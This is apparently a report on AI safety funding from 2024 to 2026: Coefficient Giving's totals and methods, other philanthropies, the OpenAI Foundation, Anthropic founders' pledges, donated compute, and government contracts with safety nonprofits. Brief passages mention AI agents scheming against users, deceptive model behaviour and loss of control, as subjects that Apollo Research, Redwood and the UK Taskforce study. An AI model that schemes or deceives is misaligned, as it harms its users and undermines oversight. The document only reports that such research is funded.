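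The team changed its approval process for that call to move faster, and Coefficient Giving later simplified approvals more widely, so that a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the investigator's. Staff also shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first talking with its founder, the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman. AISI's Alignment Project took about seven months from opening to announcing its winners. A public competition could hardly be as fast as that grant, but the comparison favors Coefficient Giving because it chose its own example and AISI had hundreds of applications to sort through.

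Even with faster approvals, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Manifund counted 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so committing $1 billion in 2026 would mean an average of about $23 million per person. Faster decisions at that scale leave less time to catch mistakes, though the people who know a grant best may well judge it better than a distant committee would. Coefficient Giving has not yet offered evidence on whether the quicker grants turn out worse.

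Coefficient Giving also tries to create new organisations. Berger writes that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to build the organisation. This takes far more work per dollar at first, so a funder that only compared the proposals it received would tend to neglect this work.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched on 9 September 2026, invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The grantmaker published a list of projects it wants someone to take on, and it hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. Funding comes in three sizes:

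| Stage | Funding available |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m |
| Seed | $2m to $20m |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more |

There is no deadline, though Coefficient Giving may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. It automatically rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. The top tier is larger than what most governments have announced for a national institute, but these are ranges on offer, and founders who apply may get nothing.

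### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It counts biosecurity separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Some of that money pays for defences against engineered pandemics, which AISI also studies.

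In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff who spend their time creating new organisations have less time to approve large grants to existing ones. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected almost to triple its total. Very large grants explain much of the difference. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from the first part of 2026. The largest in AI safety was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

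All these totals are commitments, and some of the largest cover two or three years of work, so payments in 2026 will probably be well below $1 billion. Commitments could also fall in 2027 even if interest in funding this work does not, because several big grantees would already be funded.

Another of Coefficient Giving's figures is hard to reconcile with $1 billion for AI. TNW reports that Berger estimates the organisation will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it through GiveWell's recommended health charities. That would leave about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and every other cause. Berger may have been counting payments, or using an estimate from before the August grants.

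An annual figure can also far exceed the grants made. Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but the grants funded by 30 November came to about $373 million, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. The AI total looks more reliable because Coefficient Giving had already committed at least a third of it in a single month.

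Coefficient Giving spends a good deal of its money on fieldbuilding. In 2025 it made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and in September 2026 it transferred its programme of grants for career changes to BlueDot. In 2019 it had given $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first MATS group had five fellows, and later ones have had around 100. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full time in AI safety and security. According to Berger, former participants make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some government institutes.

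### Why the counts disagree

The table sets Coefficient Giving's own totals beside other figures for the same years.

| Year | What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (own total) | $168m |
| 2024 | Technical safety team only | $46m |
| 2024 | Outside estimates of AI safety giving | about $50m to $64m |
| 2025 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (own total) | $351m |
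| 2025 | Technical safety team only | $157m |
| 2025 | One AI fund in the public database | $324.3m |
| 2025 | That fund plus one for catastrophic risks in general | $409.3m |
| 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (expected) | over $1bn |
| 2026 | The same two funds in the database, mid-October | $286.9m |

The outside estimates for 2024 are close to the $46 million that the technical safety team gave. They probably left out most of the other $122 million, which went to security and fieldbuilding. Some grants may also have been missing from the database when analysts made their estimates. Transformer's figure of $12 million for 2024 is narrower still, covering only technical alignment and oversight projects. Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2024 was therefore anywhere from $12 million to $168 million, depending on the definition.

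Manifund calculated a total of $409.3 million for 2025 by adding grants from two funds. The database listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities. The second fund covers more than AI, so the total may include work on other risks.

Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million falls between the two. It is $26.7 million more than the database's total for the AI fund, even though that fund should also include policy work, which the organisation does not mention when describing its own total. Some of the $351 million must therefore have come from the second fund, other budgets or grants missing from the database. Missing grants almost certainly explain part of the difference, because the technical safety team alone reported more than 200 grants in 2025, more than the database had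 for the entire AI fund.

The gap for 2026 is much wider. By mid-October the database listed 88 grants from the two funds, worth $286.9 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. Manifund found that the database lacked the Resolution grant, the latest grant to Redwood Research and the one for Tsimerman's institute. Adding those three, worth at least $240 million together, brings the total to about $527 million. The rest of the expected $1 billion would have to come from other unpublished grants and those made later in the year.

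The entries can also change after publication. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the second fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, a drop larger than the US center's annual appropriation. This was apparently because staff had redated some grants or moved them to another category.

These differences matter most for growth rates. Comparing $50 million for 2024 with $409 million for 2025 would suggest that Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving rose eightfold, but by its own totals it doubled. It is the dominant private donor with either 2025 figure, accounting for about 72% of that year's donations on Manifund's list at $409.3 million and about 67% at $324.3 million.

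Coefficient Giving's own totals are the best guide to how much it has decided to give, because only its staff can see every grant. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check those totals grant by grant. The database is more useful for finding out who received money, at least after a year's entries have stopped changing.

### Why it is giving faster

Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster partly because many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, sooner than before. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner, citing progress in AI models, systems that can program on their own, and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. If the decisive period is only a few years away, later funding may be of little use.

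The organisation also expects many new donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that amount, $37 billion, each year, only part would go to AI safety.

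Coefficient Giving expects other donors to arrive with far more money, and it sees this as a reason to make grants now. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans before they can use large sums well, so grants made now should leave more groups able to absorb the new money when it comes. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the new donors turning up. If they don't, Coefficient Giving may have encouraged its grantees to grow to a size that only it can support.

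Another cause is that the donors want to spend faster. Reid, who leads the organisation's global health work, writes that Good Ventures has long preferred to do so, and that its overall giving has increased mainly because Tuna and Moskovitz want this. Health charities have benefited as well as AI safety groups, and Coefficient Giving has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028.

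None of these explanations gives government spending on AI safety as a reason to give more or less. Government budgets may still influence Coefficient Giving, since a funder need not list every consideration. Berger's letter does name cuts in government development aid as one reason his staff see more good opportunities. Government cuts can therefore make a cause more attractive to Coefficient Giving, which makes it more significant that the growth of AISI and similar bodies has not led it to pull back from AI safety.

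Berger told Semafor that creating safeguards for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy to play" because government will not move as fast, and that companies should not regulate themselves. According to TNW's account of the same interview, he also thought the British and American institutes had struggled to keep staff. He described philanthropy as paying for public goods until regulators are ready. Under that view, governments could eventually take over some of the work, but Coefficient Giving has set no date or test for when it would step back.

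### Shares for a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving makes grants and also invests in a few for-profit companies that do AI safety work. In October 2026 it announced that it will normally donate the shares it receives immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will then have a financial interest in the companies.

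The purpose is to keep its work on AI policy independent. Suppose Coefficient Giving invested in a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and also funded a group campaigning for a law requiring such tests. If it kept its shares, it would profit from the law, and opponents could reasonably question its motives. Once the malaria charity owns the shares, Coefficient Giving can support the law without gaining from it directly.

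Coefficient Giving still has a small indirect interest. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and the charity might need less of that support in future if AI shares made it rich. This should seldom affect Coefficient Giving's decisions, because the charity believes it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. A bigger weakness is that the arrangement applies only by default, so Coefficient Giving could make exceptions.

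Coefficient Giving may have invested several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, according to Manifund, although the future value of the shares is unknown. Any profit will pay for mosquito nets, so the returns will not add to AI safety funding. A count of AI safety funding should include the original investment but not the later gift of shares.

The policy also does not cover shares that donors own. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives, according to Semafor, and may soon advise people whose wealth depends on the companies that its grantees examine. Giving away its own small stakes in start-ups would not remove that conflict of interest. Berger told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but the pressure on Coefficient Giving's independence will depend on how much of its money comes from such donors.

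### The new name and the search for other donors

Many AI safety organisations depend on Tuna and Moskovitz, who could lose money or change their minds about funding AI safety. Moskovitz also funds the field outside Coefficient Giving. He supplied $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors fund AI safety projects.

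Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as part of an effort to work with more donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would offer free advice to anyone who wanted to give away a significant amount. Tuna said she had always wanted to create a resource for "many donors", not only for herself and her husband. The team that works with other donors grew from two people to ten during 2025. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Joe Huston as managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

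In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its total giving rose by over 50% to more than $1 billion, so other donors' share grew from perhaps 15% to about 20%.

The reply is weaker for AI safety than those figures suggest. The Chronicle found that most of the roughly $300 million that outside donors had given over two years went to global health. If a quarter of the $200 million in 2025 went to AI safety, for example, that $50 million would have been about 14% of the $351 million total. Good Ventures is also spending faster. If Coefficient Giving gives away $2 billion in 2026, other donors would have to provide about $400 million to keep their share at 20%.

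New wealth from AI could change this. Anthropic has gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Even a small part of that money would make AI safety groups less dependent on a fortune from Facebook, but it would tie them more closely to the share prices of AI companies. Berger expects Coefficient Giving to feel some temptation to avoid risk as it works with more donors, but wants it to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets". AI safety looked like one to most philanthropists when Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015.

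## Other private funders and company money

Private funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million to AI safety in 2025, and their plans and estimates for 2026 add up to about $850 million. Both totals are sums of the estimates in Manifund's bulletin, which counts some dollars twice. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 30% of the 2026 figure, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI safety grantees. Most of the rest comes from funders linked to effective altruism. Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give far more than any of these funders, but their wealth is still mostly in shares.

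### Advisers and pooled funds

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It directed more than $75 million in 2025, including over $60 million for AI safety. Its recruitment pages listed a target of $200 million for 2026, which would make it the second largest funder in the field. Longview has since taken those pages down and said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger". An earlier version of Manifund's bulletin put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million, so outsiders' estimates of its giving have differed by more than AISI's annual budget.

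Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it works on preventing conflict (for example, through cooperation between AI systems), stopping malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and the welfare of AI systems. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that sum also covers its other interests, including animal welfare and democracy, so AI safety will get only part of it.

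The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. In its first 18 months it raised and spent more than $30 million. In an August 2026 job advertisement, Astralis said that it had "mobilized" over $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. It also aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of the money raised in 2026 may not reach grantees until the following year.

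The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also has several donors. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has about one full-time employee and gave roughly $15 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund lists $40 million in its bulletin, based on private communications, and $25 million in its grants database, which itemises only 9% of the fund's giving.

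### Two funds with the same main donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round. It relies on many part-time advisers, so more people share in judging grants than at Coefficient Giving. About 40 people can also approve quick grants between rounds, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

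Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar process. Fifteen part-time evaluators advise its donors, and it hopes to hold monthly rounds. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders matched it. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45 million, but had published no results by 1 November.

Tallinn and Moskovitz give through both funds, so the second fund adds fewer independent donors than its size suggests. Both funds badly underestimated their 2026 rounds. SFF had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million, and Lightcone Commons $15 million to $25 million. One of SFF's three tracks received $31 million instead of the expected $2 million to $4 million. Donors evidently decide late how much to give, so plans for a coming year are a poor guide to what grantees will receive.

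### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is the main donor on the list that concentrates on academic research. In 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. Manifund estimates its 2026 giving at $20 million, although by November Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from that year's three AI safety competitions.

One of the three, on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact, offers up to $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA. This total combines philanthropic, corporate and public money, so no single funder should get credit for all of it.

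### Sorting the funders

The table sorts funders into those linked to effective altruism, those independent of it, and those funded by AI companies or by shares in them. It marks doubtful cases. Most of the 2026 figures are plans or estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Effective altruism | It chooses causes by the movement's methods |
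| Macroscopic | $30m | Up to $100m | Effective altruism (doubtful) | Its founders came from the movement, but it also invested in Anthropic |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Effective altruism (doubtful) | Tallinn shares many of the movement's priorities, and Moskovitz now supplies almost half the money |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Effective altruism (doubtful) | It shares SFF's main donors, but its organisers come from the forum LessWrong |
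| BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | $7m | $23m | Effective altruism | They have close ties to the movement's donors and organisations |
| Astralis | No annual figure | $100m | Independent (doubtful) | It has many donors, but looks for neglected work as effective altruists do |
| AISTOF | $15m | $40m | Independent (doubtful) | Its founder came from finance, but it does not name its donors |
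| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Independent | It has its own donors and a broad science programme |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No annual figure | $10m | Independent | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, funds it |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | AI companies | It owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | No total | No total | AI companies (doubtful) | Their wealth is in Anthropic shares, but some may give through effective altruist organisations |

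Excluding Coefficient Giving, funders linked to effective altruism gave about $132 million in 2025 and may give $432 million in 2026. Independent funders gave $25 million and may give $170 million. The $170 million figure depends on counting Astralis and AISTOF as independent, and moving them to the first group would reduce it to $30 million.

Effective-altruism-linked funders, including Coefficient Giving, supplied about 95% of the listed money in 2025. Their share would fall to about 77% in 2026 if every funder met its estimate. Most of that fall is due to the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis, whose 2026 grants are hard to trace.

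The third group in the table includes only money from companies whose main business is AI, since rules on AI models would affect their share prices most directly. A broader definition could include money from Eric Schmidt and Moskovitz, who made their fortunes at Google and Facebook, because both companies now build advanced AI. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, so it could also belong in the group if those shares now pay for much of its giving.

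The list omits some smaller donors. The Future of Life Institute's published grants for 2025 came to $7.1 million. Some AI companies also gave cash jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, which share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Adding both sums would raise the 2025 total to about $169 million.

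### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This made it the largest American charity by assets, although it had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

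The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Manifund counts none of this as AI safety funding. Much of the money probably went to community groups, since the foundation launched a $50 million fund for them that year.

Its safety money comes under a programme called AI resilience, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme began with four areas:

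- defences against engineered pandemics
- cybersecurity for essential systems
- the safety of AI models
- AI's effects on young people

Only the third clearly fits the narrow definition of AI safety. If the foundation split the $130 million evenly, model safety would get about $33 million, less than SFF gave in 2025, but the actual split could be very different. Zaremba also said that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". A large AI resilience budget could therefore leave a modest amount for the kind of research that Redwood does.

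The foundation has not published a list of its AI resilience grantees, though it has been much more open about its other programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described several of the projects. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits and named them. Without similar detail on AI resilience, outsiders cannot tell how much is going to model safety or whether the recipients already have other donors.

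Its giving has still grown quickly. By late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all programmes and paid out almost $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund. In December, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported $1 billion in approvals over the previous eight months and hundreds of millions in payments. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be a quarter of those approvals, but it is a guess about how the foundation will divide its money, and payments in 2026 could be much lower.

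The OpenAI Foundation could afford far more than $1 billion, which is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. It is not a private foundation, so it is not bound by the US law that generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For a fund of its size, that would be more than $8 billion a year. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and health but has not given an end date or said how much each will get.

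The foundation has hired people from other funders. Its head of health grants, Jacob Trefethen, did similar work at Coefficient Giving (Associated Press, 2026), and Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. These hires make its staff more like those of existing donors, but its money still comes from OpenAI. Zaremba wants the foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate the safety of models. These institutions would presumably evaluate OpenAI's products, and bad results could lower the value of the foundation's OpenAI shares. Astralis avoids this conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

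### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the pledge has risen more than fivefold in value in 2026 because the company's shares became more valuable. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October, the founders' shares were worth about $99 billion (Sataua, 2026), so 80% of them would be worth nearly $80 billion. At the price of the November share sale, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

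None of these sums is a grant or a commitment. Anthropic describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable in its stock market filing, which Canelakes (2026) also stressed in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have also not said how much would go to AI safety.

If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years and put 10% of it into AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than three times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. A lower share price or a stronger interest in global health would reduce that amount.

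Anthropic also plans to set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, according to James Pollard of the Associated Press. That stake would be worth about $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public. The fund may support many causes besides AI safety.

Staff donations could arrive sooner than the founders' money, but probably not in 2026, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have already promised shares that could be worth billions, and Anthropic matches donations at up to three times their value. A company can record these gifts in its accounts long before a nonprofit receives any cash. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had already booked a large non-cash expense for charitable giving.

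Some of this money may pass through funders that are already in the table. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that individual donors can now join Coefficient Giving's funds for particular causes, including AI safety. If an Anthropic engineer gave $10 million from company shares that way, listing it under both employee donations and Coefficient Giving would count it twice. The gift would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but effective altruists would still choose the grants, so grantmaking wouldn't become much more independent of effective altruism.

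### Computing time and model credits

AI companies have also announced large gifts of their own products. On 13 October 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than half of AISI's budget for 2025-26.

Eleven days later, HM Treasury announced £100 million of public money for the biosecurity laboratory that will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits could make up two-thirds of the combined £300 million, and the laboratory cannot use them to pay scientists or buy equipment.

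Neither gift should be added to cash, partly because its value is so uncertain. Suppose a company gives a laboratory credits with a list price of £10 million. Running the models might cost the company £4 million, and the laboratory might have been willing to pay only £3 million for them. An announcement would probably use the £10 million. The £200 million is a maximum, so the laboratory may use less. NVIDIA's figure is also uncertain because it covers five years, and the price of a given amount of computing usually falls over time.

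Restrictions on use further reduce the value of computing credits, because a nonprofit can't use them to hire another researcher as it could with the same amount of cash. If it has too few researchers to run the experiments, extra credits may be worth very little.

Donated computing can still be very useful. Research on AI agents needs a lot of it, and a laboratory saves £20 million if it is given computing that it would otherwise have bought for that amount. It is fairest to report these gifts separately from cash and, where possible, to estimate the purchases they replace.

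The same problem affects bigger announcements. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, consisting of subsidised access to OpenAI's models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The headline figure is about as large as Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026, but safety nonprofits could not use this support to pay their staff.

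Smaller company programmes can mix cash with services. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research, covering researchers' time, the cost of using models, and work by experts from its own platform. Only the cash is comparable to an ordinary grant.

Computing is easier to value when a funder buys it from someone else. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* page advertises a job arranging purchases and rentals of computing for its AI resilience work. If the foundation rents $10 million of computing from an outside supplier and gives it to a university, the cash it paid belongs in its total, even though the university receives no money.

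## Nonprofits that take both government and philanthropic money

Several nonprofits that donors linked to effective altruism helped build also work for governments, but the public payments on record are small compared with their grants. FAR.AI leads six organisations on a European contract worth up to about €1.8 million over three years, while donors committed more than $30 million to it in 2025 alone. People have also moved from government to nonprofits. In 2026, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left to start Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

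### The Taskforce's partners

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the Taskforce that became AISI, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Hogarth recruited more and sought help from outside groups. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR, to assess risks before the Bletchley summit. The Taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research, the think tank RAND and the Center for AI Safety. Seven weeks later, Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) counted 11 partners. One new partner, Apollo Research, looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models and was helping the Taskforce study how people might lose control of AI.

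These five organisations all had roots in effective altruism or money from its donors. The other six included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the AI company Faculty.

The Taskforce did not announce any fees, so the partnerships are poor evidence that it paid its partners. A partner might have worked under contract, lent staff or shared its research. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, for instance, joined the Taskforce on secondment. The Taskforce said only that it would be "engaging with the team" at Redwood.

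The Taskforce also hired people who had worked at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match AI companies' pay and had to compete on its mission. Nonprofits were a natural place to recruit because they had already gathered researchers who would accept less money to work on safety. The government therefore benefited from training and experience that donors had paid for, whether or not it paid the nonprofits anything.

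### Contracts with a price

Procurement notices are better evidence because they name a supplier and usually a sum. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The contract covers research and tests on what AI models can do in cyberattacks and when acting on their own. DSIT first estimated its value at £2.5 million. The department received 18 bids and based 70% of the score on quality.

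That one contract is worth as much as AISI's whole Challenge Fund, so counting only AISI's grants understates how much outside research it pays for. Grants also usually give recipients more freedom, because they support projects that the researchers proposed, whereas AISI wrote the brief for this contract and invited organisations to bid for it.

RAND Europe has a smaller contract, worth £348,959, to develop ways of monitoring risks as AI spreads through critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. DSIT also signed a contract in October 2025 with SaferAI, a Paris group that works on AI risk management. The Find a Tender notice for that contract shows only one bid, and DSIT gave technical reasons for the lack of competition.

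Commercial firms compete for the same budget. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, has a two-year, £3 million research contract, which DSIT divides into projects as AISI's needs emerge (DSIT, 2025). Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, has a £5 million contract. According to Find a Tender, the work includes about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with a task, averaging 200 participants each, and 20 to 40 larger studies of AI's effects on people.

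The main European opportunity was the AI Office's €9 million tender. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* lists six lots, five on particular risks and one for software to test AI agents. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the lots on weapons and loss of control at €1.8 million each and the one on cyberattacks at €2 million. It presents the tender as an example of public money that AI safety groups were missing.

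FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Over three years, the six organisations will hold workshops on how an attack might happen, build tests, try to get dangerous help from AI models, and brief the Commission on new developments. If they received the full €1.8 million and divided it equally, each would get €100,000 a year. FAR.AI will probably receive more because it leads the group, and it also has a subcontract on the harmful manipulation lot.

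The AI Office contract was SecureBio's second major government contract for biological tests, after an award from the US center (SecureBio, 2026). A small group with rare expertise can thus sell similar work to more than one government. This may spare each government from building its own team, though the US center and the AI Office will still want tests suited to their own rules.

| Public buyer | Supplier | Work | Value |
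|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous abilities | £5m |
| AISI | Prolific | Participants for studies | £5m |
| AISI | Frontier Economics | Research projects over two years | £3m |
| AISI | RAND Europe | Monitoring risks to infrastructure | £0.35m |
| European AI Office | FAR.AI and five others | Risk models and tests for weapons | About €1.8m (tender value) |

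### How much of their income is public

FAR.AI's public share is the easiest to estimate, and it is probably well below 10% even with the manipulation subcontract included. Donors committed $30 million in 2025, and the EU lot is worth about $2 million. The EU money would be about 6% of the combined total if FAR.AI kept the whole lot, and about 3% if it kept half.

FAR.AI's philanthropic and government income also pay for different things. With donors' money, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold a third annual alignment workshop, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. The European Commission is buying a defined set of tests and reports from an organisation that donors had already built. The announcement stresses the variety of FAR.AI's backers, but one of them,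 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy.

Epoch AI publishes more detail than most. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations with stated amounts totaling about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of that, or roughly 96%. The latest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving recommended over three years, so it is probably the first year's payment and not an addition to that sum.

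Epoch has also done paid work for DSIT, ARIA and the EU AI Office, three of its 13 listed clients, alongside AI companies, investors and research groups. It does not list the fees. Public contracts would have to bring in about $2.5 million a year on top of the $22.7 million grant to make up even 10% of Epoch's income, and short consultations are unlikely to cost that much.

METR is harder to classify because its funding page lists AISI as a donor, alongside Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. METR also has a contract to help the EU AI Office assess loss of control, and describes this work as "a small part" of its income. It doesn't say how much AISI gave, so the total public share could be larger. METR is also a partner of AISI and a member of a NIST consortium, but neither role necessarily brings in money.

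METR takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Much of the expected increase in donations from Anthropic's staff will therefore be unavailable to METR. Public money could matter more to METR than to a group such as Redwood, which depends less on being seen as neutral by the companies it assesses.

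One grant dominates Redwood's finances. Coefficient Giving awarded it more than $70 million over two years, or at least $35 million a year, which is more than three times what Congress gave the US center for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the grant at $36 million, which may be one year's share. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to spend more on computing and on salaries that can attract leading researchers. Redwood has influenced government research on AI control, but the 2023 partnership does not show how much, if anything, the government paid it.

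The same is true of Apollo's work for the Taskforce. RAND, by contrast, has long earned most of its income from the US government. Philanthropy supports particular projects there, and Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million for such projects in 2023. It would therefore be a mistake to treat RAND as a whole as part of the effective altruism movement.

| Organisation | Known government work | Public share of income | Recent private funding |
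|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | EU contract and subcontract | Probably well below 10% | Over $30m committed in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Paid work for DSIT, ARIA and the EU AI Office | Probably below 10% | $68m over three years |
| METR | EU contract and AISI donation | Unknown | Many donors |
| Redwood | 2023 partnership, fee unknown | Unknown | Over $70m over two years |
| Apollo | 2023 partnership, fee unknown | Unknown | A grant from the AI Safety Fund |
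| RAND | Extensive government research | Most of RAND's total income | Over $15m from Open Philanthropy in 2023 |

### Why Irving left AISI

Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped establish training from human feedback, now one of the main ways to shape a chatbot's behaviour. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023, started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist, the title given on AISI's *Geoffrey Irving* page.

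In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left for family reasons and wanted to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called AISI his favourite job so far and planned to remain an adviser. He thought friction with the rest of government had eased in many ways, and he encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job. Nothing in his account suggests that a tight budget or political pressure drove him out.

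When Irving left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about needed the scale and model access of an AI company. He later called this "a bad take" and argued that independent groups should try other safety strategies, because companies tend to pursue a narrow set. He thought AISI was already one such group, since some of its work was valuable because it was part of the government and some because it was an independent research organisation.

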